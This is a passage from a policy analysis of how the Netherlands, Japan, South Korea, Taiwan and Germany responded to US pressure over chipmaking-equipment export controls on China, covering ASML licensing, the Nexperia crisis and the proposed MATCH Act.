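ASML had a licence to keep shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines to China during 2023, even after the Dutch regulation took effect. Each machine cost €80 million to €90 million. Shortly before the year ended, the Dutch government partly revoked the licence. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that this affected a small number of customers. DutchNews.nl, in *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), cited a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure.

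The minister could withdraw the licence early because the regulation allows the government to do so for reasons of foreign and security policy. The withdrawal stopped only the last shipments, since the licence covered only 2023. The regulation named no country, but the security assessment behind it was plainly about China. In February 2024 the new trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, defended Dutch policy more openly. Tech Monitor quotes a note in which he said that China sought foreign expertise, including Dutch lithography expertise, to make its military technology self-sufficient.

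### Bringing licences back to The Hague

The Dutch had left ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines off their control list, so in October 2023 Washington applied the zero threshold for American content to them. ASML then had to ask Washington for licences to sell these models to some Chinese customers. The Dutch could avoid the US rule by adding the machines to their own control list.

The Dutch accepted that offer on 7 September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the overlay limit from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. The government expected only nine applications at first and five a year afterwards. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a technical change because the company would now apply for licences to the Dutch government rather than the American one.

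| ASML machine | Overlay | Who has licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not a criterion | The Hague, which has granted no licences since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nm or less | The Hague, since September 2023 |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Over 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Washington for certain fabs from November 2023; The Hague since September 2024 |
| Dry DUV | Not a criterion | No licence needed under the Dutch regulation |

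Domino Theory suggests that the Dutch acted partly to spare ASML from needing two sets of licences and partly to regain some freedom to make their own decisions. That summer the press had reported that Washington might use the foreign direct product rule to make the Dutch restrict servicing as well. The Dutch later clarified that spare parts and software updates for the listed machines also needed their permission, but they did not ban servicing outright.

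Grimberg reads the episode as proof that a middle-sized country can still make its own decisions. That is true of individual licences, but the Dutch regained control over them only by adopting Washington's technical limit. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of this freedom the Dutch use because, as CSIS pointed out in 2023, the government could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

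### The longer list of 2025

Washington next offered an exemption in advance. The American equipment rule of December 2024 exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands, on the expectation that the Dutch would control them. In January 2025 the Dutch government published a much longer list, in force from 1 April, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). It added:

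- inspection tools that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer
- measuring tools that check overlay to within half a nanometre
- more types of deposition and cleaning equipment
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks
- upgrades that let a listed immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour

The last item meant that a Chinese fab now needed Dutch permission to speed up its old machines, which had been a way around the limits on new ones. The official explanation cited new technical insights and did not mention the United States. A week after publication, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from President Trump, though he described the Netherlands and the United States as aligned on China (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*,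 2025).

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing that allies were still undermining American controls by backfilling. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that he threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. The Dutch have also opposed the MATCH Act.

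The Dutch got part of the European backing they had sought since 2023. In November 2025 the EU's common list took over the control on the NXT:2000i and later machines, along with several other Dutch items. The controls on the 1970i and 1980i and on measuring and inspection tools stayed national, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). A Chinese complaint about the newest DUV machines therefore now concerns EU law, while the Netherlands alone remains responsible for the controls that stayed national.

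### Nexperia

The Dutch government had spent six years trying to limit both American control over its exports and Chinese anger over export restrictions. In autumn 2025 it faced both at once over Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of simple, cheap chips owned by the Chinese technology group Wingtech. Nexperia's chips go into airbags, lighting and power systems in cars, and carmakers cannot replace them quickly because substitutes need certification.

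Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, traces the crisis to December 2024, when Washington put Wingtech on the Entity List. Nexperia was not on the list and could still buy American goods. In September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, including Nexperia.

By the end of that month the Dutch government had used rarely invoked Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his position, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied responding to American pressure. But according to court documents cited by Tan, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might be spared the Entity List restrictions if it replaced Zhang. The American rule was clearly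 one reason for the intervention, though it may not have been the only one.

China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70% of them pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so the ban caused shortages in Europe. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that they might have to close factories.

Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on their truce, and Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year. On 1 November China said it would ease the restrictions on Nexperia. The Dutch later reversed their intervention as a gesture of goodwill, but European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026. In 2026 Washington extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027.

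Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that allies will stop cooperating if they bear the costs of American decisions without being consulted. He also considers US policy inconsistent, because the Dutch gave up EUV sales to China, yet Washington later allowed sales there of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that manufacturers can make only with EUV machines. Washington told the Dutch about the affiliates rule beforehand, but Tan compares the way it did so to a ransom note.

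The Nexperia case is weaker evidence about toolmakers than it looks. China had leverage because Nexperia is Chinese-owned and does most of its finishing work in China, and neither is true of ASML. The order of events was still discouraging for the Dutch government. It acted within days of the American rule, Chinese retaliation hit the country's car suppliers, and Washington then suspended the rule in a deal with Beijing.

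## How did Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany respond?

Japan joined the January 2023 understanding with Washington alongside the Netherlands. Its controls took effect on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the Dutch ones. Japan had to restrict a whole industry, whereas the Dutch rules mainly concerned one company.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its plan on 31 March 2023 and the final ordinance on 23 May. It needed no new law. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 already required licences for listed technology under Article 25 and for listed goods under Article 48. According to CSIS, Article 48 also lets Japan act alone when an export would obstruct international peace and security. Even so, Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, a guide for exporters, calls it close to unprecedented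 for Japan to list items without waiting for an international regime to agree. The guide sorts the 23 types by manufacturing step:

| Step | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium; tools that build a film one atomic layer at a time |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that remove voids from thin films |
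| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines; coating machines designed for EUV; EUV pellicles and the equipment that makes them |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional structures and for deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

Several of these types are useful only for EUV lithography, including three of the four in the lithography row. Chinese fabs had never been able to buy an EUV machine, so they had little reason to order the equipment that goes with one. Even in coating, which Japanese companies dominate, the list covers only machines designed for EUV. Japan was more likely to lose sales of Nikon's immersion machines and the advanced deposition and etching tools.

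### No country named

Japanese exporters need a licence to ship these machines to any destination, but the procedure varies. For 42 countries and regions, they can use a bulk licence with simpler paperwork. For the other 160 or so destinations, including China, METI decides on each export separately. South Korea is among the 42, but Japan had put it back on its list of trusted destinations only two days before the new rules took effect, after a dispute that began in 2019 (Nagasaki University, *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law*, 2023).

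The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan had no particular country in mind and was not following the United States. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* counted 20 references to China in the American announcement of October 2022. A METI official told Reuters that the American approach caused "an odd discomfort", that controlling the item was enough, and that Japan could not sanction a country unless it was involved in a conflict. Another official said Tokyo feared that singling out China would provoke retaliation, such as a ban on Japanese electric cars.

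Another official, speaking anonymously, said that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible. Nishimura said the test was whether there was a danger of military use. A commercial Chinese company that makes advanced chips could therefore fail the American test and pass the Japanese one. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens, and Hamamoto writes that applications to send advanced equipment to China face a high bar in practice.

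Japan's rules were also narrower than the American ones, which controlled everything sold to advanced Chinese fabs. A Japanese company could sell such a fab any machine that was not on Japan's list.

CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* found further gaps in Japan's rules. Japanese law does not control re-exports, so once a machine has gone to a second country under a METI licence, METI has no legal power over its onward sale. METI can ask the exporter to report such a sale but cannot punish it for failing to do so. Unlike Americans, Japanese engineers who live abroad need no licence to work for advanced Chinese fabs. Japan also had no security screening for its companies' investments in foreign chip industries.

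### Tokyo Electron and the Chinese market

Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition machines, told Reuters that Japan's export controls would have a limited effect on them, and the chip-testing company Advantest said the rules covered none of its products. Investors were less sure at first, and shares in Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon and Lasertec gave up some of their gains on the day of the announcement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. An analyst quoted there said the outcome depended on how many licences Japan approved.

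The companies were right about the first year or so. In the first three quarters of 2024, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China, according to CSIS. Tokyo Electron earns a large part of its revenue there. Chinese fabs were stockpiling equipment, including ASML's machines, and Japan's list mostly excluded equipment for older chips, so the high share does not mean that METI was approving exports of the machines it had listed. But the industry stood to lose a lot of sales if Tokyo accepted controls as broad as the American ones.

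### Pressure from both sides

In the summer of 2024, the press reported that Washington might use the foreign direct product rule against companies including Tokyo Electron and ASML. In October, the two leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on China wrote to the Japanese ambassador to ask for urgent action on equipment sales.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. According to the same report, Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off critical minerals that carmakers need.

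Japan had reason to fear Chinese retaliation. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped for some weeks in 2010, during a dispute over islands. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their regulation and three weeks before the Japanese one took effect, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences. The requirement applied to every destination, so it was not formally a reprisal against Japan, but its timing suggested a link to the Dutch and Japanese controls.

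Japan kept adding controls. In September 2024 it listed certain electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design. In December Washington exempted Japan from its new equipment rule. On 17 January 2025, two days after the Dutch announced their longer list, Japan's trade ministry, METI, proposed its own, covering testing and measuring equipment, design software and materials. Given the timing, the two governments probably coordinated their announcements. China's commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

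Those additions took effect on 28 May 2025. Newspapers counted 21 items. Some accounts included quantum computers, but TIMEWELL, which publishes Hamamoto's guides, later found no separate entry for them in the final ordinance.

Japan also made two changes that went beyond the most advanced equipment. Since 9 October 2025, its exporters have had to check the buyer and intended use of many goods that are not on the control list, including ordinary chips and inspection equipment bound for China. METI expanded its End User List by 87 names, to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, and for the first time included organisations that raise concerns about conventional weapons. A listing requires exporters to check more carefully, which is a weaker restriction than a listing on the US Entity List.

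Since 14 February 2026, Japan has also controlled equipment that contains certain FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reprogram. Exporters could previously avoid the control on these chips by building them into a larger product. According to Hamamoto, this rule does not come from the Wassenaar Arrangement either. METI opened consultation on another package in October 2026.

Chinese pressure on Japan increased in 2026, though the chip controls were not the stated reason. On 29 June China's commerce ministry added 20 Japanese organisations to its export control list and 20 more to a watch list, following a similar round in February. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026), explained the move as a response to Japanese rearmament. Most of the organisations it names work in defence, shipbuilding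 or aerospace. In September China took a measure closer to the chip trade, restricting imports from Japan of dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films. Tokyo protested, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

### Why South Korea got no exemption

South Korea had done less than Japan by the time BIS wrote its December 2024 equipment rule. BIS decided that South Korea did not have "equivalent controls" and left it off the list of exempt countries.

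Part of the reason was that South Korea's Foreign Trade Act had allowed the government to control only items that the international regimes had agreed on. An amendment of 21 August 2024 added items agreed by smaller groups of countries, which would cover an arrangement like the one between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. But CSIS found that the government had not used the new power by March 2025.

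South Korea also had more to lose. In 2022 about 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, although that figure includes foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. China had punished South Korean businesses a few years earlier, after Seoul accepted an American missile defence system. South Korea was cautious about Russia too, staying out of the sanctions in 2014 and joining them only in 2022.

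The December 2024 rules covered South Korea's toolmakers and also its most valuable product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor so that the processor can fetch data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest. BIS put HBM under the foreign direct product rule, so the two Korean companies now need an American licence to sell it to China even if they make it in South Korea.

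CSIS expected that Seoul could regain control over these sales by adopting equivalent rules. But Seoul would then have to refuse the same customers itself, and Beijing would blame it. The financial loss was probably modest, because demand from AI data centres elsewhere has raised memory prices. China lost more, since it had no other large supplier.

### From open-ended waivers to annual licences

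Samsung and SK Hynix also own memory plants in China. They invested more than $20 billion in 2020 and 2021 to buy or build facilities in Dalian and Xi'an. These plants use American machines, which the matching exemption does not cover.

The US government has changed the terms for these plants three times, starting with the one-year permissions of October 2022. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told CSIS that the next step would probably be a cap on how advanced the plants could become. Later that year BIS instead made them validated end users, which let them receive most American equipment without a licence or an annual renewal.

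The Trump administration ended this arrangement on 31 December 2025. BIS had announced the change on 29 August in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but did not intend to license expansion or upgrades. On 30 December, Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both companies had received a licence for 2026.

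An annual licence means the companies have to negotiate every year. The 2026 talks were about whether SK Hynix could install American machines in an empty cleanroom, a dust-free production hall it had built in Dalian in 2023. SK Hynix argued that this was not expansion, because the hall already existed. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reported that the company offered Washington two memory plants in New York State in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to build them for about $45 billion, and extra output from Dalian would help to pay for them. Solidigm met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. The department neither granted the licence nor formally refused it.

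Solidigm had dropped the New York plants by early December, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). The missing licence was probably not the only cause. SK Hynix had put off a stock market listing for Solidigm in October, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. As the plan collapsed, US trade officials proposed extra duties of up to 25% on South Korean products, and President Trump threatened much higher tariffs on companies that did not build in the United States.

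Lee (2026) argues in an Asia Times commentary, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. Global Times used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Samsung and SK Hynix are staying in China for now. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both are spending more on equipment at their Chinese plants through 2027, even though their access to Western tools has become less predictable.

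### Taiwan: the company complied before the government acted

TSMC produces over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and in 2019 it was making Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI processor. When Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company. TSMC depended on American equipment and customers, so it could not ignore the rule, and Washington did not need the Taiwanese government to act. Huawei had to temporarily abandon whole product lines, including consumer smartphones. Its revenue fell by 23% between 2019 and 2021, though the sale of its Honor business accounts for some of that.

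In October 2022 the Taiwanese government said it would support enforcement of the new American rules. Taiwan had its own reasons to protect the technology. Its officials regard the chip industry as a deterrent against Chinese attack, and they have limited Taiwanese chipmakers' investment in China since 2002. Among America's partners, only Taiwan singles out China in part of its export controls, treating it as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment.

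Even so, TSMC's technology continued to reach Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in Huawei's newer Ascend 910B, and the US Commerce Department opened an investigation. In January 2025 BIS imposed stricter checks on companies that make chips for others. According to CSIS, the industry widely understood the move as aimed at TSMC.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply. Three months earlier, CSIS had found no ally that had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. The listing changed little for TSMC, which already could not supply Huawei under US law. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials, parts or factory engineering and may use no US inputs. The listing also allowed Taiwan to punish breaches under its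 own law.

After the listing, TSMC still needed US permission for its plant in Nanjing. The plant lost its waiver at the same time as the Korean plants and received an annual licence for 2026 (Cao, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, 31 December 2025).

### Germany: parts for other countries' machines

Germany's main role is to supply ASML with Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers. When ASML exports a finished machine, the Dutch government decides the licence, so Dutch controls already cover the German parts inside it. Germany's own controls matter for parts that German companies sell directly to China. Chinese firms could use such parts to repair machines or build their own. The Chinese lithography company SMEE has relied on foreign components such as light sources and mirrors.

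In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop Zeiss from shipping optical components to China. According to CSIS, the German government was reluctant. Germany had long believed that trade would gradually change authoritarian countries, a belief that weakened only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In a July 2023 strategy, the government promised to review the national control list in light of new technology and the links between China's civilian and military industries.

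Germany extended that list on 17 July 2024, using the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance of 2013 to add chipmaking items such as equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching. Officials told CSIS that they wanted to align Germany with the American controls. Like the Dutch and the Japanese, they insisted that export controls apply in principle to all countries and that only sanctions can single one out, but they said that other EU members and allies are exempt in practice. Washington included Germany in the exemption of December 2024, but CSIS judged the following March that German controls had not kept pace with American ones.

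### Five governments compared

| | American lever | What was conceded | What was withheld | Chinese pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Intelligence briefings; zero threshold for some DUV machines; exemption | EUV, then immersion DUV, then measuring and inspection tools | Naming China; an entity list; a full ban on servicing | Ambassador's warning; 2025 ban on exports of Nexperia's chips |
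| Japan | January 2023 understanding; reported threat of the foreign direct product rule; exemption | 23 types of equipment in 2023; more items in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Naming China; a presumption of denial; control of re-exports | Reported threats of retaliation, with fears over critical minerals; gallium and germanium licences; measures in 2026 over rearmament |
| South Korea | Foreign direct product rule; annual licences for plants in China; tariffs | Power to control items outside the international regimes; companies' compliance on HBM | Equivalent national controls, as of March 2025 | Fear of retaliation; state media urging companies to resist |
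| Taiwan | Foreign direct product rule; TSMC's dependence on American tools and customers | TSMC's Huawei business in 2020; listing of Huawei and SMIC in 2025 | Little in public | Constant military and political pressure, mostly unrelated to chip controls |
| Germany | Requests over Zeiss; exemption | Chipmaking items on the national list in 2024 | Naming China; a public ban on optics for China | No reported threat over chip controls; carmakers hurt by the Nexperia ban |

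Japan acted before Germany and South Korea even though it sold about half of its chipmaking equipment to China, so trade with China does not explain who moved first. Legal powers explain only part of the difference. South Korea lacked the authority to go beyond the international control lists until August 2024, but Germany had that authority for years before it added chipmaking tools to its controls.

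The order in which the allies acted fits better with how much each stood to lose by complying. The first Japanese and Dutch lists covered mainly the newest machines, so companies could keep selling older ones, and each government kept the right to decide on licences. South Korean companies had factories in China that they could not easily move and that both Washington and Beijing could pressure. Washington also approached the allies at different times. It needed the Netherlands and Japan first, to prevent backfilling, and reportedly approached Germany more than a year later. Five cases are too few to show how much of the delay came from the allies and how much from Washington's priorities.

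Washington got the quickest results where US law reached a company directly, as it did with TSMC in 2020, but this gave the company's government little reason to build its own controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments clearly benefited from adopting controls, because they could then decide on their toolmakers' exports without Washington. Seoul had less to gain from the same offer, because even if it copied the American rules in full, Samsung and SK Hynix would still need Washington's permission each year to bring American machines into their plants in China.

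## Can Congress force the remaining gaps closed?

By 2026 the Netherlands, Japan and Germany had each put advanced chipmaking machines on a national control list, but none had copied the American rules on customers, parts and people. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would set allied governments a deadline to copy them. If a government missed it, Washington would apply American rules to that country's companies.

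### What allied controls leave open

The biggest gap is in the rules on sales to particular customers. An American company needs a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, while Dutch and Japanese companies generally need one only for items on their national lists, so they can supply some products that American companies can't send without a licence.

Allied rules on parts are also looser. The national lists mostly cover finished machines, so a German or Japanese supplier may be free to sell lasers or optics directly to a Chinese toolmaker.

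Japan also lets its engineers abroad work for advanced Chinese fabs, which Americans need a licence to do. The Dutch rules on spare parts and software updates cover only listed machines, so ASML can service its older dry machines in China without asking permission.

### How long could a Chinese fab run without servicing?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewritten version of the bill, extends the definition of servicing beyond repairs to include installation, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on adjusting a manufacturing process. Chipmaking machines need servicing because their parts wear out and their settings drift. In a DUV machine, for example, engineers must replace the laser's gas chamber after a certain amount of use, and the machine has to keep aligning patterns to within a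 few nanometres.

Experts disagree about how long Chinese fabs could manage without foreign help. The case for a ban depends on only the manufacturer having the necessary parts, software and know-how. But Chinese fabs have had years of warning, so they could have stored parts, trained their own engineers and kept spare machines to strip for components.

There has been no clean test of how a fab would fare without support from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. SMIC has reportedly kept making seven-nanometre chips since the American limits on support began, but it could still get help from the Dutch and Japanese.

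The damage would probably be gradual. A badly calibrated machine still prints chips, but more of them fail. Advanced chips would suffer first, because each pass in multi-patterning has to line up with the one before, while plants that make older chips can tolerate more drift. The damage also depends on how many spare parts Chinese fabs have stored, which outsiders can only guess.

### What the MATCH Act would require

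Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads the bill in the House. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors. The House received the bill on 2 April, and its Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Between those dates, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

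Both versions begin with a list of equipment and a list of factories. Officials would put a machine or component on the equipment list if no company in China or another hostile country makes a comparable one in high volume. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool is comparable only if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to buy it as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. The House committee left that judgement to officials but set a minimum list, which includes all equipment that already faces a presumption of denial in the United States or an allied country. It also suggested that they consider components such as DUV light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

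According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China. The ban would end the current arrangement, in which the Dutch government decides on each buyer.

The Senate bill names five Chinese companies as deserving comprehensive controls: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. The House committee instead covered any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which an earlier defence law had singled out. It also treated every Chinese toolmaker as a covered facility. This would close the gap on parts, because a supplier that needs a licence to sell to an advanced fab would also need one to sell to a toolmaker such as SMEE.

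Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. New foreign-owned plants would not qualify. The exemption applies only to the bill's own controls, so the Korean companies would still have to negotiate annual licences.

Once the bill became law, the Commerce and State Departments would have to open talks with each allied country that makes listed equipment. They would ask its government for two kinds of control:

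- a licence requirement for listed equipment going anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial
- the same for any item within reach of US law that is going to a covered factory, whether or not it is on a list

Officials would also ask the allies to require licences for servicing. The allies could use their own legal methods as long as these had "the same practical effect" as the American rules.

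| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence needed, and officials must refuse it | Licence needed, but the text is unclear on whether officials should normally refuse it |

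The House bill also had a 150-day deadline when introduced, but the committee gave allied governments three more months. Chinese fabs can use those months to stockpile, as they did while the Dutch controls were pending in 2023. Both versions would allow an extension only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps to comply, and officials would have to explain to Congress how they were preventing stockpiling in the meantime.

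### What happens to a country that misses the deadline?

Officials would report to Congress on which allies had complied. Under the Senate bill, they could list a country as a holdout only after certifying that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm US national security. The House version does not set those conditions.

The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to the holdout's companies. The bill covers foreign-made products that contain any controlled American parts, and products with a chip that was presumably made with American tools. BIS already claims this authority over advanced chipmaking machines but exempts those shipped from 33 countries. The MATCH Act would remove the exemption for holdouts and extend these controls from listed machines to practically everything sold to a covered factory.

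A company can ship the hypothetical $10 million etching machine with a $40 Taiwanese chip inside from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese fab today without an American licence. If the Dutch government missed the deadline, US law would prohibit the sale. The Senate wording goes slightly further than the House wording because it counts all American content, not only controlled parts, so an ordinary American cable would be enough to bring a machine under the ban.

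The Commerce Department could also regulate components without claiming authority over the whole machine. ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington can already set conditions on how a foreign company uses an American part. Officials would send the heads of the toolmaking companies letters explaining the new rules and penalties, which would put pressure on the firms as well as their governments.

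The House version would treat servicing more strictly than exports in one respect. Read literally, it would require an American licence for servicing at every covered factory if a single country held out, even when the engineers came from a country that had complied. It would also seem to apply to a Japanese engineer whom a Chinese fab employs to maintain a foreign machine, although Washington would find that hard to enforce. It would not stop that engineer from working on a purely Chinese machine, so it would only partly close the gap on allied citizens.

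If a holdout country later adopted the controls, US officials could lift the American ones but would not have to. If the country then weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding that it had. The House version counts lenient licensing as weakening controls, so US officials would be monitoring how Dutch and Japanese officials handle individual applications. The House version would expire five years after enactment, though the Commerce Department could probably keep similar rules under its general export control powers.

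### Would the bill treat American firms more fairly?

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. Supporters want equal treatment for American toolmakers, which lose sales that foreign rivals can still make. The House committee wrote this aim into the text, which bars officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries.

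This argument applies well to Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. It applies poorly to ASML, because no American company makes lithography machines, so none loses sales to ASML. The case for restricting ASML has to rest on what Chinese fabs can produce with its machines.

Supporters also say diplomacy is slow, since the head of BIS was still complaining about backfilling in mid-2025. Opponents can reply that the Dutch have added to their control list twice since 2023, and that Washington has slowed down too. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States has not substantively updated its own chip controls since December 2024. In that time the Trump administration has argued over whether to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 AI chips to China.

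Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related bills. If Congress passed the MATCH Act anyway, the administration would have to negotiate the controls and judge the results. Congress can set the deadline, but it cannot easily stop officials who dislike the law from accepting weak allied rules as having the same practical effect.

### Sovereignty, retaliation and substitution

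The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty, saying that partners should not treat each other this way (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill's defenders can answer that each ally could still write its own rules, and that American law would apply only if it chose not to.

When the Dutch listed ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines in 2024, they regained the right to decide each licence on its merits. Under the MATCH Act they would have to apply a presumption of denial and accept American scrutiny of their decisions. They would still process the applications but have little left to decide, so they have less reason to comply than they did in 2024.

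Chinese retaliation is another worry. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers China's reaction when senators moved to add the bill to the defence budget law in July. China has already restricted gallium and germanium, and its ban on Nexperia's chips hurt European carmakers. An ally could tell Beijing that American law left it no choice, but this excuse works best for a government that does nothing and lets Washington impose the controls. A government that meets the deadline has to adopt the controls in its own name, so fear of China is a reason to miss the deadline.

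The bill could also raise memory chip prices by making it harder for CXMT and YMTC to add capacity. The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants limits the increase, since Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China could keep operating. Buyers would mainly lose future supply from the Chinese companies, which matters only if they would have bought it.

Critics also expect the controls to speed up Chinese substitution, because a fab that cannot buy foreign tools has to buy Chinese ones. The bill would partly address this by focusing on equipment that China cannot yet match and denying Chinese toolmakers the foreign parts they need to catch up. However, equipment on the House version's minimum list would stay there even after Chinese companies had matched it. Allied firms would then lose sales without the ban holding China back.

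Toolmakers in a holdout country would also find it harder to escape US control by replacing American parts. Cutting the American share from 15% to 5% would not be enough, because a company would have to remove every controlled part and every chip made with American tools.

### From committee to the defence bill

Few bills on export controls pass by themselves, so the sponsors attached theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July 2026 the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's package of agreed amendments would include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track them. The House passed its own defence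 bill that month, according to the Office of Speaker Johnson's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* notes that all three bills passed their House committees by large bipartisan majorities. Three conservative groups wrote to House leaders urging them to keep the bills in the final text. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* mentions a committee report that recommends the MATCH Act as a response to China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

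The negotiators seem to have combined the two versions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the defence bill would give allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban, which is closer to the House position. The most disputed question, how often permission would be granted, is left to the officials who issue the licences.

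### The Dutch and European campaign

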